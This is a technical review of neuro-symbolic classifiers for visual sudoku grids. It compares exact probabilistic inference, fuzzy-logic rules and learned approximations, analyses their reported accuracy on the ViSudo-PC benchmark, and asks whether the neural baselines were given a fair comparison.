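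The product is wrong because the pairs aren't independent. If the first cell differs from both of the others, those two must each hold one of the two remaining digits, so they differ from each other with probability 1/2, not 2/3. The probability that all three differ is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 6/27.

On a full grid the error can be huge, and the product can be too high or too low. For the untrained network, the product is $(8/9)^{810}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-42}$, which is too high by a factor of about $10^{14}$. For the valid 9×9 grid from earlier, where the network gave the correct digit 0.99 in every cell, the exact probability of "valid" was about 0.44, but the product is only about 0.13 if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other digits. It is too low because one wrong digit in a valid grid clashes with two or three other cells, and the product counts each clash as a separate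 risk.

### Compiling the rules and counting exactly

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the sum exactly. It extends ProbLog by letting a neural network supply the probabilities of facts. A programmer writes the rules, and the digit network gives a probability for each possible digit in each cell.

Valentin and colleagues describe how DeepProbLog computes the probability of "valid". It first collects all the combinations of facts that prove "valid" into one logical formula, called the provenance of the query. It then compiles the formula into a form that allows exact arithmetic.

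Compilation is necessary because proofs can overlap. In the house alarm example, adding the probabilities of a burglary (0.1) and an earthquake (0.05) would double-count the case where both happen. If the compiler rewrites "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or no burglary but an earthquake", the two cases no longer overlap, and their probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. Doing this throughout the formula produces a circuit of additions and multiplications. The system can reuse this circuit with new probabilities, and derivatives pass back through it to the digit network.

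DeepProbLog's answer is exact as long as the digits are independent given the images. However, the formula and the circuit it builds can each grow exponentially. Because a cell holds exactly one digit, DeepProbLog also adds variables and rules to prevent a cell from having several digits at once, which makes the formula even larger.

*A-NeSI* tested exact inference on sudoku with semantic loss, a close relative of this method that also compiles the rules into a circuit. Compilation was almost instant for 4×4 grids but hadn't finished after four hours for 9×9 grids, though a different compiler or encoding might do better. *A-NeSI* didn't include DeepProbLog itself in that comparison. *NeuPSL* also left it out, explaining that the task was hard to scale and that an implementation by non-experts might make DeepProbLog look worse than it is.

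### Replacing probabilities with degrees of truth

NeuPSL avoids the sum by using Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In this logic, "a and b" has the truth value $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. The rules become penalties that are easy to minimise.

Two cells in one column can't both hold a 4. If the statement "this cell holds a 4" has truth values $a$ and $b$ for the two cells, the violation of this rule is $\max(0, a+b-1)$. For the two 4s in the example grid, that is 0.93 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.92, almost the same as the probability that both are 4s. But for two cells with values of 0.5, the violation is zero, while the probability would be 0.25.

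The system gives each rule a weight and adds up the weighted violations, optionally squared, to get the energy. Inference finds the truth values with the lowest energy. Each violation is flat up to a point and then rises, so the total is convex, and any minimum an optimiser finds is the lowest one. NeuPSL uses an optimiser that solves many small problems and makes their answers agree. A 9×9 grid would need 7,290 rules of the kind above, one for each digit and each pair of cells that must differ, which is far fewer than the $10^{81}$ possible assignments.

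To train the digit network, NeuPSL fixes the known label, finds the best values for the unknowns, and uses the remaining energy as the loss. Satisfied rules have no effect on the network. Each violated rule pushes the digit values in the direction that reduces the violation, so the rule about the two 4s would lower both values. Only the inference step is convex, so training the network is as prone to bad solutions as training any other deep-learning system.

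A network that has learned nothing can fully satisfy the no-repeat rules above. If it gives all four digits a value of 0.25 in every cell, no pair comes close to violating a rule, since 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 is negative. *NeuPSL* notes that minimising the energy can lead to degenerate solutions, and its training procedure includes separate measures against them.

NeuPSL can also reason about several examples at once. If the same image of a zero appears in two addition problems, one sum might allow it to be a 2 or a 3 while the other rules those out. The same applies when an image appears in several sudoku grids. A method that handles each grid separately can only combine this evidence indirectly, through the weights of the digit network.

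### Fuzzy rules that behave differently from their logical equivalents

Logic Tensor Networks also use truth values between 0 and 1, but they train by making a set of fuzzy formulas as true as possible. In *Designing Logic Tensor Networks for Visual Sudoku puzzle classification*, Morra, Azzari and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of writing the rules of sudoku in this framework. In the main version they tested, the rule is that no two cells in the same row, column or block are equal. The truth value of "equal" depends on the distance between the network's digit probabilities for the two cells, and a distance of zero gives a truth value of 1.

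This measure of equality differs from the probability that the digits match. If the network gives all four possible digits equal probability for both images, the distance between its outputs is zero and the two cells count as definitely equal, although the probability of a match would be only 1/4. Counting the cells as equal breaks the rules, so training pushes the network to tell the images apart.

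The phrase "all pairs differ" also needs a fuzzy meaning. If $a_i$ is the degree to which pair $i$ differs, Morra and colleagues use

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the value of the worst pair. The result depends heavily on $p$ for a 4×4 grid in which 55 pairs fully differ and one fully matches.

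| $p$ | Truth of "all pairs differ" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

The grid is invalid, so only the last of these values is close to the logical answer. But high values of $p$ early in training kept the network from converging, because they put nearly all of the correction on the worst pairs. Morra and colleagues therefore trained with either $p = 2$ or $p$ rising from 1 to 10, and used $p = 1{,}000$ only when classifying grids.

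As printed, their formula for invalid grids requires only that there is a pair for which "if the two cells share a row, column or block, they are equal". In ordinary logic, any two cells that share none of these meet that condition, so the formula is true of valid grids as well. It should require two cells that share one of these and are equal. The fuzzy version averages over many pairs, so it can still provide a useful training signal, and results on all four kinds of image were better when the invalid grids were included. But a person checking the rules by eye might not notice that the formula doesn't mean what its designers intended.

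Even correct rules can behave differently depending on their wording. On a completed grid, "no digit appears twice in a row" and "every digit appears in the row" are equivalent, but their fuzzy versions have different values and derivatives. Under NeuPSL's version of "and", combining a statement that has a truth value of 0.6 with itself gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Probabilistic logic doesn't have this problem, because equivalent statements are true in the same possible worlds and so have the same probability.

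Morra and colleagues ran out of memory when one formula joined all the cells in the grid with "and", possibly because of the software they used. They switched to separate constraints on pairs of cells. Neither Logic Tensor Networks nor NeuPSL limits how far its values can be from the probability of the label.

### Training a second network to do the inference

A-NeSI keeps the probabilistic definition of the label but trains a neural network to estimate the result. It can make training data for this second network without any images:

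1. Draw random digit probabilities, as if they were the outputs of a digit network.
2. Draw a digit for each cell from those probabilities.
3. Apply the rules to the digits to get the correct output.
4. Train the second network, called the prediction model, to predict that output from the probabilities in step 1.

The rules can label any number of these examples. A-NeSI trains the digit network by passing its outputs for a real grid through the prediction model and adjusting the digit network to make the correct label more probable. This only requires derivatives of the prediction model, so the rules don't have to be differentiable.

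The random probabilities in step 1 need to vary. At the start of training, the digit network gives almost the same flat probabilities for every image. If the prediction model were trained only on those, it would learn to ignore its input. A-NeSI therefore fits a distribution to the digit network's 2,500 most recent outputs and keeps it spread out. On sudoku, it also trains the prediction model alone for 50 rounds before the digit network starts to learn.

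Whole sudoku grids would be poor training examples, because random digits almost never form a valid grid. A-NeSI instead uses one small network to predict whether the digits differ in each pair of cells that must differ. For a valid grid, the digit network learns by maximising the product of these pairwise probabilities, as in the three-cell example. *A-NeSI* describes the independence assumption behind this as "clearly, wrong", but found that it trained the digit network well enough.

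In sudoku, the prediction model isn't actually needed for the pairs. If two cells are independent, the probability that they differ is

$$1 - \sum_k p_i(k)\,p_j(k),$$

which a computer can calculate exactly with nine multiplications on a 9×9 grid. The network learns to approximate a one-line formula, and the larger error comes from multiplying the pairs together. So sudoku is a weak test of whether a neural network can replace hard inference. Other tasks in the same paper, such as finding the shortest path across a map, are better tests because no such formula is available.

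A-NeSI runs in polynomial time, but its error has no bound. If the prediction model is inaccurate, the corrections that reach the digit network are systematically wrong, and averaging over more examples won't fix them. This seems to have happened in the shortest-path experiments, where A-NeSI did well on 12×12 maps but poorly on 30×30 maps. Its developers attribute the poor results to a prediction model that wasn't accurate enough.

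### Discarding a grid at the first repeated digit

DPNL goes back to the exact sum but tries to avoid examining most of the assignments. It fills in the grid one cell at a time. After each step, a small program called an oracle checks the grid and returns one of three answers: every way of completing it produces the label, no way does, or it's too early to tell. DPNL continues only in the third case, by choosing an empty cell and trying each possible digit there.

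For sudoku, Valentin and colleagues use an oracle that rejects a grid as soon as a digit repeats in a row, column or block. In the three-cell example, three of the nine ways to fill the first two cells repeat a digit, so the search drops them without trying anything in the third cell. It tries all three digits in the third cell for the other six and finds the six assignments without repeats, giving the correct 6/27. This eliminates few assignments here, but in a 9×9 grid with ten possible digits per cell, rejecting a repeat in the first two cells eliminates $10^{79}$ assignments in one step.

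The answer is exact if every verdict the oracle returns is correct and it always returns one for a completed grid. It doesn't have to detect every dead end. For example, if the digits around an empty cell already include all nine possibilities, no digit can go there, but this oracle leaves the grid undecided because it doesn't contain a repeat yet. DPNL then tries every digit in that cell and rejects each one, which takes extra time but doesn't change the result.

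Rejecting bad grids early doesn't make exact search practical for 9×9 grids. An empty cell could always be filled with a repeated digit, so the oracle can never classify an incomplete grid as valid. The search therefore has to reach every valid grid separately. There are only 288 valid 4×4 grids with four digits, but there are $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ valid 9×9 grids with nine. Even with no dead ends and a billion grids per second, one sum would take about 200,000 years.

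ApproxDPNL, the approximate version, can stop early. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the label, starting at 0 and 1. When the oracle accepts a partly or fully filled grid, ApproxDPNL adds the probability of that grid's digits to the lower bound. When the oracle rejects one, ApproxDPNL subtracts that probability from the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of everything the search hasn't yet settled.

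Suppose we want the probability that the cells in the two-cell example differ. The search first tries a 1 on the left, which has probability 0.9. A 1 on the right would make the cells the same, so the upper bound falls by 0.18 to 0.82. A 2 on the right would make them different, so the lower bound rises to 0.72. Before the search tries a 2 on the left, we know that the answer lies between 0.72 and 0.82. The midpoint is 0.77, and the exact value is 0.74.

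The user can stop the search when the gap is small enough or when time runs out. Methods such as Scallop give a weaker guarantee. They keep a fixed number of the most probable proofs, which limits the work but doesn't show how much probability they have dropped.

A correct bound can still be too loose to be useful. When a network is undecided about most digits, every possible grid has a very low probability, and the search can run out of time while the bounds are still far apart. The guarantee also covers only the probability of the label, whereas training depends on its derivatives, and two functions with similar values can have quite different derivatives. On 4×4 grids, accuracy was near chance, at 53%, with a time limit of 0.06 seconds per grid and rose to 88% with 0.08 seconds, although the bounds were valid in both cases.

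This may explain why Valentin and colleagues started the 9×9 experiments with a digit classifier that they had already trained for four passes through its data. They don't specify which labels they used in that pretraining. If they used digit labels, as is usual for such a classifier, the 9×9 result shows that the search can improve an existing digit network. It doesn't show that grid labels alone can train one.

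### What decides the label of a new grid

A system can train its digit network with one method and label new grids with another, so the rules used in training don't necessarily determine the final labels.

| System | What it approximates | Guarantee | Basis for the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Nothing | Exact probability | Rules |
| NeuPSL | Replaces probabilities with truth values | Lowest energy for the given digits | Weighted fuzzy rules |
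| Logic Tensor Networks | Replaces probabilities, "all" and "some" with fuzzy versions | None on the label's probability | Fuzzy rules, or a separate network |
| A-NeSI | Estimates the result of inference | None on the error | Rules, or the prediction model |
| DPNL | Nothing in exact mode; unexplored grids otherwise | Exact probability, or upper and lower bounds | Rules, plus an estimate for unexplored grids |

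A-NeSI can predict labels in two ways. In symbolic prediction, it takes the most likely digit in each cell and applies the ordinary rules, as FFNSL does. A person can trace the label back to the repeated digits, and the prediction model is not used after training. In neural prediction, the prediction model outputs the label. For sudoku, it predicts separately for each pair whether the digits differ. A person could see which pair it flagged, but no explicit rule compares the two digits.

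The two modes performed almost identically on sudoku, so neural prediction had no advantage that would justify giving up the rules. They differed on harder problems, such as adding two 15-digit numbers, where the basic version of A-NeSI was right 76% of the time with symbolic prediction and 55% with neural prediction, although both used the same digit network.

Morra and colleagues found a sharper split between learning to tell digits apart and learning to check a sudoku. In one of their designs, a separate network was trained to label the whole grid, while the rules of sudoku linked its output to the digit network during training. The grid network did no better than chance, but the digit network had learned from the rules to tell digits apart, since applying the rules to its predictions separated valid from invalid grids well.

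Even when rules do make the decision, how they handle uncertainty can change the label. If every cell in the valid 9×9 grid is read with 99% confidence, exact inference would reject the grid because of the independence assumption, but symbolic prediction would accept it. Fuzzy no-repeat rules like those described above would also accept it, because no pair's truth values add up to more than 1.

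## How accurate are these classifiers on the visual sudoku benchmark?

On 4×4 grids of handwritten digits, the best classifiers with sudoku's rules built in label about 90% of grids correctly, while a network trained only on pixels and grid labels does no better than guessing. On 9×9 grids, the best accuracy falls to 62%, or 76% if the digit network gets extra training first. Nearly all of these results come from ViSudo-PC, the benchmark that forbids cell labels.

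### What the benchmark contains

Augustine and colleagues took the images for ViSudo-PC from four collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST-ML (handwritten English letters), FMNIST (clothing, shoes and bags) and KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters). They kept the training and test images separate. The benchmark has five tasks, which differ in the symbols a grid can contain.

| Task | Symbols in the grids |
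|---|---|
| Basic | The first 4 or 9 symbols of one collection |
| Random label per split | A random set of 4 or 9 symbols, the same in every grid of a dataset |
| Random label per puzzle | A new random set for each grid |
| Random label per cell | Up to 16 or 81 different symbols in one grid |
| Transfer | One set for training and another for testing, such as 0–3 and then 4–7 |

The last three tasks are hard for a classifier with one output per symbol. In Transfer, for example, it has no output for any of the test symbols, so it would have to judge whether two images show the same symbol without identifying either one. Augustine and colleagues reported results only for the first two tasks, and none of the later studies discussed here gives a score for the other three.

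The generator makes an invalid grid by replacing one image in a valid grid or swapping two. After each change, it has a 50% chance of making another, so half of the invalid grids have a single corruption, and the average is two. These grids are much harder to spot than randomly filled ones, which would be full of repeats. If a classifier misreads one digit in a valid grid, the result looks exactly like a grid with one replaced digit, and the classifier can distinguish the two only by the image in that cell.

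A setting called overlap controls how often images recur. At its highest value, the generator adds two randomly chosen repeats for every original image, so an image appears about three times on average. This favors systems that can combine evidence from several grids.

The data include labels for individual cells, but only for debugging. Training sets range from 1 to 100 valid grids, with an equal number of invalid ones. So when Augustine and colleagues write "50 training puzzles", they may mean 50 valid and 50 invalid grids.

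### Why reading digits well isn't enough

The obvious approach is to train an ordinary image classifier on labelled digits, use it to read every cell, and check the result against the rules. If the classifier reads each cell correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it reads a whole grid correctly with probability $a^{16}$ for a 4×4 grid or $a^{81}$ for a 9×9 grid. Augustine and colleagues calculated this probability for the best published classifier on each collection.

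| Image source | One image correct | All 16 correct | All 81 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.91% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| KMNIST | 99.15% | 87.2% | 50.1% |
| FMNIST | 96.91% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| EMNIST | 91.59% | 24.5% | 0.08% |

(For MNIST they print 98.57% for both grid sizes. The 9×9 figure seems to be a misprint, since 0.9991 multiplied by itself 81 times is 0.930.)

These figures apply only to valid grids, where almost any misreading creates a repeat. Misreading an invalid grid rarely does any harm, because the error would have to remove every repeat in the grid. If half of the test grids are valid, the accuracy of this approach is therefore roughly

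$$\frac{1 + a^{n}}{2},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells. On 9×9 grids of Japanese characters, that gives 75%.

The formula also shows that a classifier can score near 50% even when it recognizes individual digits fairly well. At 95% accuracy per cell, it would read fewer than 2% of valid 9×9 grids without an error, so it would label almost every grid "invalid" and score 51%.

With labelled digits and the best MNIST classifier, the same approach should reach about 96% accuracy on 9×9 grids. None of the systems below comes close, so the ban on cell labels accounts for much of ViSudo-PC's difficulty.

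### Ranking valid grids above invalid ones

The first results use AuROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen valid grid higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AuROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AuROC doesn't depend on the cutoff score above which a grid counts as valid.

Augustine and colleagues compared three models on 4×4 grids, using the Basic task and 50 training puzzles: NeuPSL, the system based on weighted fuzzy rules; the pixels-to-label network; and a network that received the true symbol in every cell and only had to learn what makes a grid valid. Morra and colleagues later tested Logic Tensor Networks on the same benchmark, also with 50 training puzzles, and compared their results with the published NeuPSL scores. The last column shows the results for their best version.

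| Image source | Pixel network | Network given true symbols | NeuPSL | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| EMNIST-ML | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| FMNIST | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| KMNIST | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The pixel network learned nothing useful from any of the four collections. The network given the true symbols did better, but its score of 0.71 is still poor for a model that doesn't have to recognize images. Learning the rules from so few grids is hard even when every symbol is known. NeuPSL is given the rules, so it can beat the network with the true symbols on MNIST even though it has to learn to recognize the digits.

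On KMNIST, however, NeuPSL scored below the network given the true symbols, and its results varied a lot between the ten datasets (a standard deviation of 0.12).

NeuPSL did better on letters than on Japanese characters, even though the best image classifiers are much less accurate on letters. One likely reason is that a 4×4 Basic grid uses only the first four symbols of a collection. The published accuracy for letters comes from a test with 47 classes, including digits, and many of the confusions in that test can't occur among four symbols.

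In the task with a random set of symbols for each dataset, NeuPSL again beat the network given the true symbols in almost every combination of image sources. NeuPSL performed worst when the combination included KMNIST.

The Logic Tensor Network results look better than NeuPSL's on three of the four collections, but they are less stable. Some runs never got beyond a trivial solution, and the standard deviations for the best version range from 0.09 to 0.14. Morra and colleagues suggest that when symbols are hard to classify, judging whether two images match may be more robust than naming each one. That would fit the large gain on KMNIST but not the loss on EMNIST-ML.

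The most accurate version was the only one trained on invalid grids as well as valid ones. But it also trained for 500 passes through the data, compared with 200 and 300 for the other two versions, so the invalid grids may not fully explain its higher accuracy.

In the design that uses a separate network to label whole grids, that network scored 0.52 on MNIST, while applying the rules to the digit predictions scored 0.85. Morra and colleagues call their experiments, which came out of a graduate course, preliminary. They report severe overfitting in many configurations.

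### Fewer images, used more often

In the original *NeuPSL* experiments, the system learned from very little data when images recurred. NeuPSL labelled 70% of test grids correctly after training on 16 grids made from about 64 different images, with each image filling four cells on average. The pixel network and the network given the true digits both failed to generalise even with 256 images in 64 grids.

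By then, NeuPSL's digit network could classify the four digits with 93% accuracy, although it was trained without digit labels. By the formula above, reading cells with 93% accuracy and applying the rules would give about 66% accuracy, close to the 70% NeuPSL achieved.

Augustine and colleagues found the same pattern in ViSudo-PC. More overlap helped NeuPSL a lot and the network with the true symbols a little, while the pixel network stayed at chance. The smaller improvement can't come from reasoning across grids, and they suggest that the network with the true symbols may benefit from fewer distinct images.

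### Accuracy on small and large grids

Later studies include 9×9 grids and report accuracy, which is the share of test grids labelled correctly. The table combines results on MNIST digits from *A-NeSI* and from Valentin and colleagues, who introduced DPNL.

| Method | 4×4 | 9×9 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network (CNN) | 0.515 | 0.512 | *A-NeSI* |
| NeuPSL | 0.897 | 0.515 | *A-NeSI* |
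| Exact inference with semantic loss | 0.867 | Did not finish | *A-NeSI* |
| A-NeSI | 0.898 | 0.62 | *A-NeSI* |
| A-NeSI, pre-trained digit network | – | 0.723 | Valentin and colleagues |
| DPNL, exact | 0.912 | Did not finish | Valentin and colleagues |
| DPNL, with a time limit | 0.890 | 0.757 (pre-trained) | Valentin and colleagues |

Valentin and colleagues copied the scores for the pixel network, NeuPSL and the standard version of A-NeSI from the A-NeSI paper. They print 0.512 for NeuPSL on 9×9 grids, but the original score is 0.515. Because Augustine and colleagues had published neither accuracies nor 9×9 results for NeuPSL, A-NeSI's developers had run it themselves. They used 100 valid and 100 invalid training grids with no overlap, and averaged over ten datasets.

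On 4×4 grids, every method with built-in rules is at least 35 percentage points more accurate than the pixel network. The differences between those methods are much smaller and harder to interpret. DPNL leads A-NeSI by 1.4 points, but the standard deviations between runs are 1.1 points for DPNL and 2.1 for A-NeSI. Valentin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.902 for exact DPNL in their separate experiments with time limits, which would reduce its lead to less than half a point.

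Semantic loss and exact DPNL both do exact inference by computing the full sum over digit assignments, so they should give the same probability for the same digit predictions. Yet DPNL scored 0.912 and semantic loss 0.867, presumably because of differences in training setup, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. This gap is three times as large as DPNL's lead over A-NeSI, so the table isn't good evidence that exact inference is either more or less accurate than A-NeSI's approximation.

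On 9×9 grids, A-NeSI was the only method tested in its paper that did better than chance. DPNL scored higher, but it started with a pre-trained digit network. When Valentin and colleagues gave A-NeSI the same pre-training, its accuracy rose about ten percentage points, from 0.62 to 0.723, which left it about three points below DPNL.

The benchmark bans digit labels. If the pre-training used them, both of the higher scores also violate the rules, and A-NeSI's 0.62 is the best 9×9 result that follows them.

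The comparison lacks a simple baseline that combines the pre-trained digit network with the rules of sudoku, without further training. If the network read 99% of digits correctly, this baseline would score about 72%, almost the same as pre-trained A-NeSI. Without it, it's hard to tell how much either system learned from the grid labels.

### The drop from 90% to 62%

A-NeSI's symbolic mode reads the most likely digit in each cell and applies the rules. The formula $(1 + a^n)/2$ describes exactly this procedure, so we can solve it for $a$ to estimate how well A-NeSI reads digits. The lower accuracy on large grids in the table does not by itself show that A-NeSI learns to read digits much less well there.

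| Result | Accuracy on grids | Implied accuracy per cell |
|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI, 4×4 | 0.897 | 98.6% |
| A-NeSI, 9×9 | 0.62 | 98.3% |
| A-NeSI, 9×9, pre-trained | 0.723 | 99.0% |

These estimates assume that reading errors are independent and that the system catches every invalid grid. But they suggest that the digit network reads each digit nearly as accurately on large grids as on small ones. Most of the fall in accuracy comes from having to read 81 digits correctly instead of 16.

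By the same estimate, DPNL's accuracy of 0.757 corresponds to reading about 99.2% of cells correctly, though the formula fits DPNL less well because DPNL uses probabilities to label a grid. A system that reads the cells and then checks the rules would need to read 99.87% of cells correctly to reach 95% accuracy on 9×9 grids. That is hard to learn from 200 grid labels, even with perfect knowledge of the rules.

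### Running times

A-NeSI trained for about 20 minutes on 4×4 grids and 38 minutes on 9×9 grids, using one graphics card. Exact inference with semantic loss took 1 hour and 16 minutes on the 4×4 grids but made only 300 passes through the data, compared with A-NeSI's 5,000, so each pass took about 63 times as long.

A DPNL run on 4×4 grids took about 45 minutes with exact inference. Stopping inference once its bounds were close enough cut this to 12 minutes with almost no loss of accuracy (0.910), and setting a fixed time limit cut it to 5 minutes. On 9×9 grids, DPNL needed between 1 hour 43 minutes and 3 hours 33 minutes. The two groups used different hardware, so these times only roughly indicate which method is faster.

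Labelling a new grid with DPNL can also be slow. Valentin and colleagues allowed the search 0.25 seconds per grid during training on 9×9 puzzles, but up to 200 seconds at test time. A-NeSI's symbolic mode needs one pass of the digit network over the cells and at most 810 comparisons.

### Sampling one solution at a time

*Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies of up to 95% on 4×4 grids, but with different data and probably a different measure. "Symbol grounding" here means working out which digit each image stands for.

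Instead of summing over all the ways to fill a grid, their method keeps one valid filling for each training grid and treats it as a guess at the digits. Training repeats these steps:

1. Change the guess slightly. The method keeps two diagonally opposite 2×2 blocks, swaps two digits in them, and asks a constraint solver to fill in the other two blocks so that the grid is valid again.
2. Compare the probabilities that the digit network gives to the new guess and the old one. If the new guess is more probable, accept it. If not, accept it with probability $(P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})^{1/\gamma}$.
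3. Train the digit network as if the current guess were the correct labels.

The temperature $\gamma$ falls during training. If a new guess is half as probable as the old one, the method accepts it half the time at $\gamma = 1$, but only about once in a thousand times at $\gamma = 0.1$. The high temperature early on lets the method abandon bad guesses before the network has learned to reproduce them. As the temperature falls, the guesses change less often. In a final stage, the network trains only on grids where its readings already satisfy the rules.

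Changing two blocks and letting the solver repair the rest matters a lot. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version that moves between valid fillings by swapping digits throughout the grid, but it often got stuck. The ranges below cover three schedules for lowering the temperature.

| Training grids | Simpler version | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.3% | 64.8–66.9% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 81.5–85.5% |
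| 300 | 63.4% | 90.8–93.5% |
| 500 | 69.8% | 92.9–95.4% |

These percentages can't reliably be compared with the accuracies for DPNL and A-NeSI. Li and colleagues report the percentage of "correctly predicted boards", and two of their baselines score 0% at every training size. On a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid grids, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The most likely explanation is that all the test grids are valid and a prediction counts as correct when the predicted digits obey the rules.

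If so, 85.5% with 100 training grids would correspond to about 93% on a balanced test set, slightly above exact DPNL's 91.2%. This is a rough conversion between two different datasets. The study also has no end-to-end network, so it only compares ways of training a logic-based classifier.

The weakest part of the comparison is the baseline meant to represent semantic loss and DeepProbLog. Li and colleagues considered the exact versions intractable on their tasks and replaced them with a sampling-based version, which never scored above 5.8%. But exact inference is feasible on 4×4 grids, where semantic loss reached 86.7% on ViSudo-PC. The low baseline scores therefore reflect the sampled version, and the gap between the new method and exact inference on small grids is probably much narrower than reported.

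## Were the neural networks given a fair chance?

The neural networks that lost to logic-based classifiers on sudoku grids were small, had few training grids, and lacked information that the winning systems had. Their scores are good evidence that this information helps. Other networks have learned to solve sudokus from examples alone, so these scores are poor evidence of what neural networks can do.

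### What each system started with

Cunnington and colleagues compared FFNSL with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a CNN-LSTM, a neural network designed to classify sequences. Both used the output of the same digit network as FFNSL, not pixels. That digit network had already trained on 24,674 labelled images for 4×4 grids and 54,078 for 9×9 grids. Cunnington and colleagues write that the CNN-LSTM could count as a concept bottleneck model. So FFNSL beat other ways of getting from digits to a label, but this experiment didn't include an end-to-end network.

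The NeuPSL experiments did include one, the pixel network, alongside the network given the true symbols, which the *NeuPSL* paper calls an "unfair" advantage.

| System | Digits | Which cells share a row, column or block | Rules of sudoku | Training grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNSL | From a pre-trained network | Supplied | Learned | 320 |
| FFNSL, harder 4×4 version | From a pre-trained network | Only coordinates and division | Learned | 320 |
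| Random forest | From a pre-trained network | Not supplied | Learned | 320 and 32,000 |
| CNN-LSTM | From a pre-trained network | Not supplied | Learned | 320 and 32,000 |
| Random forest with extra features, 9×9 | From a pre-trained network | Supplied | Mostly supplied | At least 320 |
| NeuPSL | Learned from grid labels | Supplied | Supplied | 50 |
| Pixel network | Learned from grid labels | Not supplied | Learned | 50 |
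| Network given true symbols | Supplied | Not supplied | Learned | 50 |

The last three rows describe the ViSudo-PC tests, where the count may cover only the valid grids.

### What the information was worth

On ViSudo-PC's MNIST grids, the network given pixels had an AuROC of 0.51, and the network given the true symbols had 0.71. Any system with both the true symbols and the correct rules would score 1. Perfect digit recognition therefore adds about 0.20, and the rules add another 0.29. That 0.29 would be the same whether the rules were written in probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic or a few lines of ordinary code.

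The clearest evidence on whether the FFNSL comparison was fair comes from a random forest given extra features. When trained on 320 grids, the ordinary forest and the CNN-LSTM did much worse than FFNSL. On 4×4 grids they needed 100 times as much data to come close, and on 9×9 grids they failed completely. Cunnington and colleagues then gave the forest three true-or-false features, one each for rows, columns and blocks, and it performed about as well as FFNSL.

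These features seem to record whether a digit appears twice in the same row, column or block. If so, the forest only had to learn that a grid is invalid when any of the three is true. Cunnington and colleagues acknowledge that this is more help than FFNSL received. The result shows that a learner without logic can match FFNSL when its features already encode most of the solution, but not how the forest would have done with only the grid's layout.

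In the harder 4×4 version, FFNSL had to work out rows, columns and blocks from coordinates and still beat both competitors, which suggests that the layout doesn't explain its whole lead. The rest of the lead probably comes from the language in which FFNSL writes rules. A rule can test whether two cells contain the same digit, whatever it is, by using the variable N for both. A decision tree that receives the digits as separate inputs has to test for two 1s, two 2s and so on.

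Cunnington and colleagues compared confidence-based penalties with constant ones only on training sets full of rotated digits, so these experiments don't show what the probabilities add on ordinary images. The probabilities matter more in systems that have to learn to recognize digits from grid labels.

### Learning 7,290 clashes one at a time

A rough count shows why a general-purpose learner struggles with so little data. A 4×4 grid has 56 pairs of cells that must differ and four possible digits, so there are 224 possible clashes, such as "the first two cells in the top row both hold a 3". A 9×9 grid has 7,290 possible clashes. One rule about rows covers every row clash, but a learner that treats each cell as a separate input has no built-in way to apply what it learns about one pair of cells to another.

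Cunnington and colleagues made each invalid grid by changing one digit to match another in the same row, column or block. This usually created only one or a few clashes, because the grids have blank cells.

| | Invalid training grids | Grids per specific clash, 4×4 | Grids per specific clash, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training set | 160 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Large training set | 16,000 | 71 | 2.2 |

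This fits the results. The competitors did well only on 4×4 grids with the large training set, which contains dozens of examples of each clash. For 9×9 grids, even a training set of 32,000 contains only a couple of examples of each.

The network with the true symbols had the same problem on ViSudo-PC. Fifty invalid 4×4 grids, with two corruptions each on average, contain a few hundred clashes, or one or two of each kind.

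A network could instead apply the same small comparison network to every pair of cells in a row, column or block, and learn from the grid labels what a match means. This design would build in the layout of the grid but not the rules. None of the experiments in the table includes such a network, although comparing against one is the most obvious way to test whether logic has an advantage over a neural network with the same information.

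### Is it a fair fight if one side knows the rules?

One could object that a small, generic network trained on 50 grids was bound to lose to a system with the rules of sudoku built in. The usual reply is that logic-based methods are meant to use such knowledge. People already know the rules, and a method that can use them shouldn't have to rediscover them from thousands of examples.

If the aim is to build a sudoku checker from 50 labelled grids, it would be silly to withhold the rules, and NeuPSL is a much better choice than the pixel network. But people who ask whether readable models are less accurate than black boxes usually have a different question in mind. To answer that question, a comparison should give both systems the same information, or at least give the network enough data to make up for what it lacks.

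The quality of the baselines is also a concern. *NeuPSL* leaves out rival logic-based systems because non-experts might implement them badly, but that risk applies equally to a neural baseline built by researchers whose main interest is logic. Augustine and colleagues took settings for all three of their models from that earlier paper and left the rest at default values, so NeuPSL wasn't specially tuned for the new images either.

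They also wrongly describe both networks as ending in a softmax layer with a single output. A softmax with one output always returns 1, so every grid would get the same score. The network with the true symbols couldn't have scored 0.71 that way, so "softmax" is probably a misprint for "sigmoid".

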